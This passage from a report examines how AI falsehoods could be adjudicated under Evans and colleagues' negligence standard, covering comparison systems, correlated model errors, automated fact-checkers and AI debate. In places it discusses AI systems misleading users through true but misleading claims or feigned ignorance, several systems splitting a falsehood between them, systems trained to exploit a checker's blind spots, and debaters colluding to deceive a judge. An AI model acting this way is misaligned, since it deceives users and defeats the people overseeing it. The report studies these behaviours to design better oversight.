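| Evaluators, with all evidence | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Comparison systems, if the shop's files include a laboratory report that mentions only UVB | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Comparison systems, if the files hold only a supplier's label promising "UV protection" | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The system's false statement was negligent if the laboratory report was in its files, but not if it had only the label. If the shop had the report but never loaded it into the system, Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold the shop responsible, as if the report had been in the system's files.

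### What the listener took the statement to mean

"Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest, but false if it means largest in volume. Evans and colleagues weight the readings by what listeners would think, because the rule is meant to stop people from being deceived. They suggest that a reading's weight could be defined precisely as the probability listeners would give to the system saying, if asked to clarify, that it had meant that reading.

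An adjudicator could estimate the weights with a survey. If 160 of 200 shoppers chose the broad reading of the hat claim, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, and the evaluators' score would lie between roughly 0.18 and 0.28. The verdict would be the same anywhere in that range.

Averaging the readings creates a loophole, though. A seller could reword the claim so that only 60% of shoppers took the false reading. The score would rise to 0.41 and the claim would pass, even though it misled most customers. An adjudicator could prevent this by requiring each reading that at least, say, a quarter of listeners would take to pass on its own. Some innocently ambiguous statements would then fail, but a system can usually avoid them by choosing clearer words.

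People disagree about what plain sentences imply more than an adjudicator might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Everyone agreed on some pairs, while on others the answers split almost evenly three ways. Nine language models then predicted the most popular answer, and their majority vote was right only 72% of the time. When all nine were wrong, about half of their errors came from labelling a pair a contradiction when most people did not. Models may therefore be a poor substitute for a survey in important cases.

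Splitting a statement into claims also affects the result. Evans and colleagues would judge each claim separately, in the context of the earlier ones. Averaging the scores instead could hide a false claim, since nine claims with scores of 0.99 and one with a score of 0.02 average 0.89. But separate judgements can miss a weak argument. Five independent claims that are each 80% likely to be true would each pass easily, but the chance that they are all true is only 33%. If the system states a conclusion that needs all five, the adjudicator should score the conclusion too.

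There is also good reason to give interpretation and fact-finding to different people, since someone who already knows the evidence can choose whichever reading produces the verdict they want. If a seller says that its hats never fade, for example, one faded hat makes the claim false on a strict reading, but not on a looser reading that fading is rare. Evans and colleagues recommend the separation mainly for consistency and transparency, and because software may be able to do one job before it can do the other.

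### What a statement implies without saying it

Joe Collman's critique of the 2021 proposal argues that people learn from the fact that a system made a statement in a particular situation, as well as from its words. In his example, a user expects a system to output "Everything is fine" normally and "Kittens are cute" if there has been a nuclear launch. The system knows there has been no launch but outputs "Kittens are cute". This output would mislead the user about the launch, so it would be absurd for an adjudicator to investigate whether kittens are cute.

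The weights can handle this example because nearly every listener who knew the arrangement would expect the system to say it had meant "there has been a launch". That reading would get almost all the weight, and its accuracy score would be near zero. Collman accepts that translation works here, but only because the code is so simple.

His harder example is the remark that Steve is the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game. The listener changes many beliefs about Steve at once, some becoming more accurate and others less. If a statement fails whenever it makes any belief less accurate, almost no description of anyone will pass. But if improving most beliefs is enough to pass, a system can plant one damaging false impression among several accurate ones.

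The hat seller could exploit this by saying its hats got top marks in a UVB test. The statement is true, but many shoppers would conclude that the hats protect them from ultraviolet light in general. An adjudicator could ask shoppers what they concluded and treat a very common inference as part of the claim. American advertising regulators already do something like this when they judge the overall impression an advertisement gives a reasonable consumer. The method suits narrow subjects where the inference is predictable, but nobody could list in advance all the inferences people might draw from an open-ended conversation.

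*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports experiments in which truthful evidence was enough to deceive AI agents into holding a false belief. The experiments did not measure how easily people would be misled in the same way.

Collman also describes how several systems could divide a false conclusion between them. Each system would state one part that was not quite negligent, and the user would put the parts together. An adjudicator who examined the systems one at a time would find nothing to punish. Users can sometimes expose such tricks with follow-up questions, but Collman doubts they will know what to ask.

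This objection holds for open-ended conversation. Evans and colleagues chose not to have the rule cover true but misleading statements, so a statement can be correctly ruled not false even when it misled the user. Collman also worries that a rule against false statements will push manipulative systems towards true but misleading ones, just when users begin to trust AI systems more. This is plausible for systems with something to gain from misleading people, but nobody can test it until such a rule is in force.

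### How likely the statement is to be true

Evans and colleagues would let the developer and others responsible for the system argue that its statement was true. Evaluators can score even a forecast, for example by comparing a prediction of the weather on a particular day next year with the usual weather in that area. For vague statements, the score measures how close the statement is to the truth instead of how likely it is to be true. "It will happen around 2pm" might score 0.9 if the event happens at 2:10 and 0.1 if it happens at 3:30.

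A threshold of 0.4 is lenient because it allows unhedged statements that are more likely false than true. It also cannot suit every field and wording, so an adjudicator could require 0.9 for unhedged statements about medical cover and a lower score for hedged ones.

Statements that contain a probability need a further exception. Evans and colleagues would not call a probability negligent when it lies between the evaluators' estimate and the one comparison systems would have given. Suppose evaluators now put the chance of a flood at 70%, comparison systems would have put it at 30%, and the system told a homeowner 50%. The system's estimate was wrong, but it was closer to the evaluators' figure than the comparison systems' estimate was.

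This step depends on evaluators understanding the subject at least as well as the system does. In 2021 a group of human experts could outperform AI systems on almost any question, given enough time, but that is less true now. When evaluators cannot check a claim, penalising it may deprive users of knowledge the system has, while accepting it lets the system lie. Adjudicators could check the claim using AI systems they already trust, but the same problem arises in deciding which systems to trust.

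### Contested questions and caveats

On some questions, well-informed people confidently hold opposite views without any of them making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues give the effect of minimum wages on employment as an example. They propose that evaluators penalise overconfident answers to such questions rather than try to settle them. It would be negligent to state without qualification that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment. A system could still say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, if it added that many people interpret the evidence differently.

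Under the proposal, a system could contradict even a strong consensus if it added a caveat. It could say that the Earth seems flat to it, for example, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This would let systems express a correct minority view when evaluators and experts are wrong. But a precise probability wouldn't count as a caveat. A system that claims to have considered all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is still overconfident, because it suggests that nobody needs to look further.

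Adjudicators would still have to decide which questions are contested. Evans and colleagues suggest treating a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer. This test helps with the shape of the Earth but less with political questions, where the two sides may disagree about who has investigated thoroughly.

The proposal could also fill answers with caveats that people ignore, as most do with terms of service. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that hedge less, which would give developers a reason to use caveats only where needed. But some people will read the answers through software that shortens them, and Collman points out that it may remove the caveats. A highly skilled deceiver might also mislead people despite a caveat, so the standard could require a system that contradicts the consensus to state what the consensus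 is.

Collman's main objection is about capable systems that claim not to know. Suppose a user thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and believes the system would say "I have no idea" 10% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. When the system says it has no idea, the user should lower their estimate to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%. A system that knows the claim is true can therefore mislead the user by saying it has no idea, and under the proposal this looks like the safest possible answer.

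One reply is that "I have no idea" is a statement about the system, and it can be false. An adjudicator could ask the system the same question many times, in different words and from different accounts. If it nearly always answered confidently and correctly, its claim not to know was probably false. Evans and colleagues include such statements in their scheme but admit that, without reliable ways to inspect a system's internal workings, there will often be too little evidence to judge them.

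It would also help if the system professed ignorance equally often whether the claim was true or false, because the user in the example would then stay at 50%. A system that always declined to discuss a topic would meet this condition, but would be less useful. Similarly, users may learn that a system is right 80% of the time when it expresses "very low confidence", and start reading those words as 80%. An adjudicator can't detect this mismatch from one answer, but could find it by comparing many of the system's answers with the truth.

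These replies weaken Collman's objection without removing it. Evans and colleagues write that less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood, but this is wrong as a general rule. A hedge makes the claim about the world less likely to be negligently false, but it adds a claim about the system's own knowledge, which may itself be false. An adjudicator can catch crude false modesty by repeating questions, but would probably miss a system that professed ignorance to only one user, for reasons nobody could reproduce.

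### What other systems would have recognised

The particular system's ability does not matter in the last step. If it did, a hat company could use a poor system as an excuse and would have less reason to pay for a better one. Similarly, in negligence cases, English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver.

Small developers can comply without matching the best system's knowledge. A weak system can say "I don't know", or give the shopper the laboratory report without summarising it. It can't safely make confident claims on subjects it handles badly.

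Evans and colleagues describe two ways to make the comparison. An adjudicator could put other sales systems in the same position, with the same files and the same question. If almost all of them said that the hats block only UVB, or that they didn't know, the original claim was negligent. This method is easy to explain to a court or the public, but it requires several systems built for similar work, and they may all have learned to exaggerate because they earn money from sales. The adjudicator could instead build an honest sales system for comparison, though this would be expensive to repeat in every field.

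The alternative is the scoring method in the worked example. The adjudicator trains a varied group of AI systems to predict the evaluators' accuracy scores, and limits their computing resources so that they represent a fair standard. These systems only have to judge claims, so one group can cover many fields. However, statements as different as a sales pitch and a medical answer are difficult to score consistently.

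Both methods depend on recreating what was knowable at the time. A model released after newspapers have exposed the hats may classify the claim as false only because its training data included the coverage. The adjudicator therefore needs preserved copies of older models and of the documents and web pages they could have accessed. If a chatbot gave outdated information because it couldn't search the web, the adjudicator would also have to decide whether its developer should have let it search, or at least trained it to warn that its information might be out of date.

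The word "feasible" also leaves open how to combine the scores of several comparison systems. Suppose five systems give the hat claim 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.42, just above the threshold, so the claim is not negligent, even though three of the five systems rated it as false. If the adjudicator uses the median instead, the score is 0.1 and the claim is negligent. Some people might think a claim is negligent if even one ordinary system detected the error. An adjudicator should choose the rule before hearing cases, because it can determine the verdict.

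### When the comparison systems make the same mistake

Comparison systems are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose five systems each miss a particular type of falsehood 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will miss it about 6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a majority will miss it 20% of the time, so a careless developer is excused more than three times as often.

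Language models seem to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no such connection. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong, sometimes by all choosing the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the official answers could explain part of this agreement, especially among the best models, which make few errors of their own.

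The pattern persists in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on judging which of two responses was better, and measured how closely the models' errors matched on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

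By a standard formula, n judges with average error correlation r are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. The three models are therefore equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9, and adding five weaker, openly published models raised this to 3.8. But adding weaker models may reduce an adjudicator's accuracy. The larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

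Kohli found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of most of the 100 human judges, so on ambiguous sentences the models may only have taken a minority reading.

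Errors in forecasts are even more strongly correlated, though the figures need more careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Even excellent forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

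None of these experiments used comparison systems to judge negligence, and preferences between responses are not plain facts. Still, their results make it unsafe to treat agreement among five systems as five independent pieces of evidence. If every system had learned from the same advertising that "UV protection" means complete protection, they would all score the hat claim highly and the seller would be excused.

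Evans and colleagues could answer that this is the right result, since no system of the time recognised the error. But it may still have been feasible to build one that did. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An adjudicator could likewise find negligence if comparison systems missed the error at first but caught it when told to check the laboratory report, a step any developer could have built in.

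Shared errors do more damage if the evaluators rely on the same models. Both the models and the evaluators would then rate a common misconception highly, and the adjudicator would not notice that it was false. Both could also give a true but unfamiliar claim a low rating, which would lead to a penalty. Evaluators therefore need evidence from outside the models, such as documents, measurements and human experts.

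Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which mistakes the judges share. For the hat case, an adjudicator could give the comparison systems claims about sunglasses and sun cream that laboratories had already shown to be true or false. If the systems all misjudged those claims, the adjudicator would have little reason to trust their agreement about hats.

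Comparison systems should also score without seeing each other's answers. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of the smallest language models consistently became confident in known falsehoods after talking among themselves. Two larger models came to believe the false claims in 83% and 88% of simulated runs, while four others rejected them. All of these models were small, so leading systems may do better, but separate scoring avoids the risk with little extra effort.

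### New evidence and rising thresholds

Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken ruling can make every AI system less likely to repeat a true claim. Evans and colleagues would therefore mark many rulings as provisional and keep re-examining them, even without a new complaint. They suggest watching prediction markets, where people bet on the answers to questions, and reopening a ruling when the odds change. If a penalised statement turned out to be true, the adjudicator would cancel the penalty where possible.

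Suppose new tests showed that the hats block UVA after all. The accuracy of the broad reading might rise from 0.05 to 0.90 and the evaluators' score from 0.23 to 0.91. The adjudicator would return the fine, though it could not restore the sales lost in the meantime.

New evidence can also lead evaluators to mark down a statement that passed. It doesn't change the comparison systems' score, which depends on what was knowable at the time of the statement. The developer would therefore face a penalty only if comparison systems from that time had already given the claim a low score. Repeating the claim after the new evidence appeared would be much harder to excuse.

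The standard also becomes stricter as comparison systems improve. If the hat claim gets 0.55 from this year's systems but 0.25 from those of two years later, a seller who makes it then will be negligent on the same evidence. Adjudicators can tighten the standard sooner by raising the threshold. At 0.6, even the seller who relied on the supplier's label would be negligent today. Evans and colleagues favour starting leniently, while AI falsehoods are easy to spot and do little harm, and demanding more as systems get better at both misleading people and avoiding mistakes. A higher threshold also catches more statements that are merely uncertain, so developers will add more caveats. To be fair to developers, the new threshold should apply only to statements made after the change.

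Comparing a system with better ones may do little about errors that they all share, since the most accurate models agree most often when they are wrong. An adjudicator could publish a correction of such an error and treat it as available to every system from that date. A system that repeated the error after that could no longer be excused on the grounds that every other system made it too.

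## Checking statements by machine, and its errors

An adjudicator who surveys listeners, gathers evidence and consults preserved comparison systems could spend days on one disputed sentence, while a popular chatbot produces millions a day. Even quick human checks are too slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), members of the public who were paid to check AI-written sentences each got through about 25 an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, to check a million sentences once. Certifiers would also struggle to check enough answers by hand, because if a system states one negligent falsehood in a thousand answers, they must check thousands just to estimate the rate.

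Evans and colleagues therefore reserve the full procedure for a few cases. Cheap, publicly available software would examine any mildly suspicious statement and pass doubtful ones on for a closer check. A small number would reach a panel of subject experts, or a jury of randomly chosen people with time to study the issue, who would publish detailed reasons. A case could also go straight to the full procedure if someone, such as the deployer, paid for it. The adjudication body could investigate these cases thoroughly because there would be few of them.

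The automated checks are meant only to predict the panel's verdicts. To build them, the body could send the panel a random sample of statements, tune the software to reproduce the panel's verdicts, and publish how often the two agree on a fresh sample. People who trust the panel would then have a reason to trust the software. The sample has to include statements the software cleared, because a panel that saw only flagged statements would never find the false ones the software missed.

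A drawback of publishing the software is that a developer could train its own system against it until every answer passed. This might make the system more truthful, or it might teach the system the kinds of falsehood that the software overlooks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, mention an experiment in which AI systems trained to convince a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. An adjudication body could keep a different, unpublished checker for spot checks.

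### How an automated fact-checker works

Many current checkers follow a pattern set by two earlier ones. FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a long text into small claims and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches the web for evidence. Suppose an insurer's assistant tells a patient, "Your plan doesn't cover this operation. It is still experimental, and the regulator hasn't approved it." A checker of this kind would split the statement into three claims and check each one separately.

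The checker first extracts the claims, here one about the plan, one about the operation's experimental status and one about approval. Language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long documents, so the checker in *DEER* (2025) works through a report in batches of sentences, with the whole text as context. *DEER* reports that its checker extracts claims as well as people do, although another language model, GPT-5, did the scoring.

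Next, the checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It is still experimental" becomes a sentence that names the operation. The checker also discards sentences that nobody could verify, such as hypothetical examples. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that treating these as claims can unfairly penalise a system. This step can remove a lot of material. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues collected statements from 14 benchmarks, the standard test sets for fact-checkers, and had a language model assess each one by itself. The model classed about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" was.

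The checker then looks for evidence. It might find the approval in the regulator's register and the operation's status in clinical guidelines, but no web search will find the patient's policy, so the adjudicator has to supply it. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives a checking program written instructions based on the skills of professional fact-checkers. The instructions rank sources in four tiers of reliability, explain how to test whether two sources are independent, and give criteria for when to stop searching. They also cover quotations cut short and facts taken out of context.

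Once it has the evidence, the checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) concludes that a language model's success at this depends partly on how the evidence is arranged in its input. A checker that has the full 80-page policy may still miss the exception that covers the patient if it appears halfway through.

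Finally, the checker combines the labels. A percentage like FActScore's can hide one serious falsehood among several true claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, labelling a whole sentence contradicted or inconclusive if any part of it is.

### How accurate the checkers are

Seo and colleagues tested only the judging step. They gave 13 checkers a document and a statement, and asked whether the document supported the statement. They also found that 6.7% of the 1,749 examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among the models tested without worked examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, with 86 out of 100 on a measure that gives supported and unsupported statements equal weight. OpenAI's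 o1 did best overall once the instructions included nine worked examples. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the wrong labels affect any model tested on the same benchmarks.

MiniCheck did noticeably worse than the best model on examples that required several steps of reasoning. Checking statements against insurance policies often requires such reasoning, since one clause may exclude a treatment and another restore it for certain patients.

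A document can support a statement and still be outdated or wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares claims in AI-written research reports with the wider scientific literature. It searches broadly, examines each document it finds using detailed questions, and repeats the search until it has enough evidence or reaches a set limit. On their benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. The same team built both the checker and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

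Their most useful finding for adjudicators is that human experts often misjudged claims. The team recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports on questions from fields they had published in. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualification. The specialists knew that there were tests but not which claims they were, and they got only 60.8% of the tests right.

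Huang and colleagues then required an AI checker to submit evidence when it disagreed with the recorded verdict, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same claims again. Even so, an expert panel would probably do better judging competing cases with evidence than investigating a bare claim.

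Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something close to the first two stages of the tiered design. They had an AI checker and members of the public judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. The checker investigated each sentence 50 times, adopted the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Its verdict matched a careful human label for 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several.

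People did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. The human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so that figure is probably slightly too high. The more serious problem is that, by the study's figures, about 125 of the checker's 236 mistakes were above the cut-off, where no person would have seen them. An adjudication body would find such mistakes only through complaints or random samples.

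Professional fact-checkers also favour a mixture of people and software. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) reports that they have repeatedly been sceptical of tools meant to replace them entirely. Evidence from specialised subjects partly supports this scepticism. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites an evaluation in which AI judges were less than 55% accurate and weakest at verifying evidence.

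### Different answers to the same question

HealthDay (2026) reported in March that ChatGPT had earned a "D" for judging more than 700 scientific and medical claims, and that it often gave different answers to the same question. The story came from a Washington State University press release, *AI gets a D*, about a paper from the previous autumn. That paper, *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), tested ChatGPT on 719 hypotheses from nine marketing and management journals, none of them medical. The researchers used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, in mid-2025. HealthDay named neither model.

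GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time. The "D" comes from an adjustment for guessing, which lowers 80% to 60% because a coin toss would score 50%. Even 60% overstates the model's ability, because it recognised only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support. A checker with this tendency would miss most falsehoods. The model could have scored 80% overall only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%.

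Cicek and colleagues gave the model each hypothesis ten times in identical words. It was right all ten times for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times for 13.9%, so its answer varied for only about 13%. An adjudicator can detect this variation by repeating the question, as Jain and colleagues did, and send the cases with split answers to people. Consistent errors are harder to deal with because repetition makes them look reliable.

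These figures don't give an error rate for a modern fact-checker, because the model had to predict a study's result, whereas a fact-checker would normally look for the study. Cicek and colleagues also acknowledge that a hypothesis can be true even if one study failed to support it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if falsehoods are rare. Suppose an AI system makes a million statements, of which 1,000 are negligent falsehoods. A cheap checker catches 90% of the falsehoods and wrongly flags 2% of the other statements:

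- falsehoods found: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980
- share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ 20,880 = about 4%

If 5% of the statements were negligent falsehoods, the same checker would find 45,000 of them and raise 19,000 false alarms, so about 70% of its flags would be right. As AI systems become more truthful, each flag from an unchanged checker is therefore less likely to be right. The number of flags is also a poor estimate of how often a system states falsehoods, unless someone corrects for the checker's errors.

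Only about 4% of the simpler checker's flags are correct, which rules out penalties based on it alone, but it has still reduced a million statements to 20,880. The fuller check then has to separate the 900 falsehoods from the false alarms. If it upholds 90% of the correct flags, it will confirm 810 falsehoods, and its usefulness will depend on how many false alarms it also upholds.

| Share of false alarms that the fuller check upholds | Wrong findings | Share of all findings that are right |
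|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,990 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 1,998 | 29% |
| 2% | 400 | 67% |
| 0.2% | 40 | 95% |

For 19 findings in 20 to be right, the fuller check can uphold at most about one false alarm in 470. This is harder than it sounds, because every false alarm has already misled one checker. If the fuller check uses a similar language model, it may repeat the same mistakes, and the result could be closer to the top row of the table.

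It would also be hard to prove that a checker was this accurate. A benchmark with 6.7% of its labels wrong can't confirm an error rate of 0.2%. If the fuller check cleared all of 1,500 randomly chosen false alarms, the adjudication body could be 95% confident that the check upheld fewer than 0.2% of false alarms. But people would first have to establish beyond reasonable doubt that all 1,500 statements were acceptable.

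People could do the fuller check, but it would be slow. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study got through about 14 of the harder sentences an hour. At that rate, getting one opinion on each of 20,880 flags would take nearly 1,500 hours.

Alternatively, the body could make the first checker more cautious about flagging statements. If it caught 60% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other statements, it would find 600 falsehoods and raise 999 false alarms, so about 38% of its flags would be right. The fuller check would have only 1,599 statements to examine, but the first checker would miss 400 falsehoods instead of 100. Missing that many might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for medical advice.

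### When the system knows more than its judges

These calculations assume that somebody can eventually establish the truth. Evans and colleagues say people may one day be like a hunter-gatherer asked to assess whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is one way to help a less informed judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds, each trying to expose weaknesses in the other's case, and the judge chooses between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend against a capable opponent than to expose. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The judge then hears only one side, like an adjudicator who hears only from the developer.

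Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested judges on difficult questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Software checked the debaters' quotations against the text and marked the genuine ones, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

Later experiments dealt with facts about the world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease before and after questioning AI advisers that cited sources. Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and selected participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their subject. Each person read one debate between two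 copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The team also tested AI models as judges.

| Judges | Accuracy without → with debate | Accuracy without → with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| AI models, Khan and colleagues | 48% → 76% | 48% → 54% |
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
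| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

The largest gains come from Khan and colleagues' experiment, in which judges had no access to the story and so learned something new from any genuine quotation. Of the experiments, it is the least like an ordinary dispute, because an adjudicator can normally read the document in question, such as an insurance policy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

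The results for people are encouraging but modest. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited judges with false beliefs, so the judges' accuracy started below 50%, and debate raised it only slightly above chance. Among judges who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with 61.3% of everyone in that analysis. An adjudication body could therefore treat low confidence after a debate as a reason to send the case to the panel.

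The evidence against relying on one adviser is stronger. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, only 49% of participants who began with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes in its review of such experiments that judges tend to agree more often with a stronger adviser. They therefore tend to be right less often. An adjudicator who let the developer's system explain its own statement unchallenged might do worse than one who heard no explanation.

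AI judges are less predictable. Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate could have been chance, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, clearly got worse, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each case until they agreed. This reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, often because a majority with the right answer switched to the wrong one. A unanimous verdict from cheap models after discussion could therefore be a poor substitute for the fuller check.

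Elasky and colleagues suggest why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can verify. One system proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an adjudication body could test for both conditions before using a critic and judge.

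Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single independent critique might therefore be a practical part of the fuller check. But in the pairings where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. An adjudicator would therefore miss fewer falsehoods but raise about as many false alarms, which are the larger problem when falsehoods are rare.

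### Helping people check for themselves

An AI system can also help a human judge by collecting evidence without arguing for an answer. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of assistance on sentences about which their checker was unsure. Only one significantly improved people's accuracy, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people the search results and selected quotations, but not the checker's reasoning or verdict.

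When people saw the checker's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they did better if it was right and worse if it was wrong, with no clear benefit overall. Showing them opposing AI-written cases in a one-round debate made no significant difference. Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to an adjudicator's work, because participants checked real chatbot statements and could search the web themselves.

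In a larger follow-up, participants saw the search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Using these votes for the doubtful sentences and the AI checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. By a third round, participants had become much better at checking without help. The evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence reduced it. An adjudication body would need to keep testing whether its tools helped its staff.

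Even 84.5% accuracy would be far too low for the fuller check in the million-statement example. If people were equally accurate on falsehoods and false alarms, they would uphold about 760 of the 900 falsehoods and 3,100 of the 19,980 false alarms, so only about one in five of the upheld findings would be right.

### From experiments to real disputes

Judges in the debate experiments received two answers, one of which was correct, but an adjudicator may find that a statement is true on one reading and false on another, or that the evidence doesn't settle it. The judges also never had to decide whether an AI system of the time could have recognised the falsehood, which is half of the test for negligence.

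The two sides in the debate experiments were equally likely to be right, so judges had no reason to favour either beforehand. Among the cheap checker's flags, the side defending the statement would be right about 96% of the time. A judge who was 88% accurate on both false and acceptable statements, like the people in Khan and colleagues' debates, would uphold 792 correct flags and about 2,400 false alarms, so three in four of the upheld flags would be wrong. The judge would have to presume that a flagged statement was acceptable and demand strong evidence to overturn that presumption, which judges in the experiments did not have to do.

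Debate also depends on the two systems opposing each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Two copies of one model could also mislead the judge without intending to, if both had learned the same misconception and neither challenged it.

In most of these experiments, the two debaters were equally capable. In a real dispute, the developer could use its best unreleased model and a team of specialists, while the patient might have only a free chatbot. An adjudicator could reduce the developer's advantage by giving both sides the same AI system and access to the same documents, and by having software verify every quotation, as Khan and colleagues did.

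## Measuring how often a system states falsehoods

An adjudicator rules on one statement at a time, but a certifier has to judge a whole system, usually before any customer has used it. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring how often the system states negligent falsehoods on average and how bad they are in the worst case. The average is easier to estimate. The certifier asks the system many questions, grades the answers and calculates a rate. But the rate depends on which questions the certifier asks and how it counts the answers, and a developer can exploit both.

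### Questions and units

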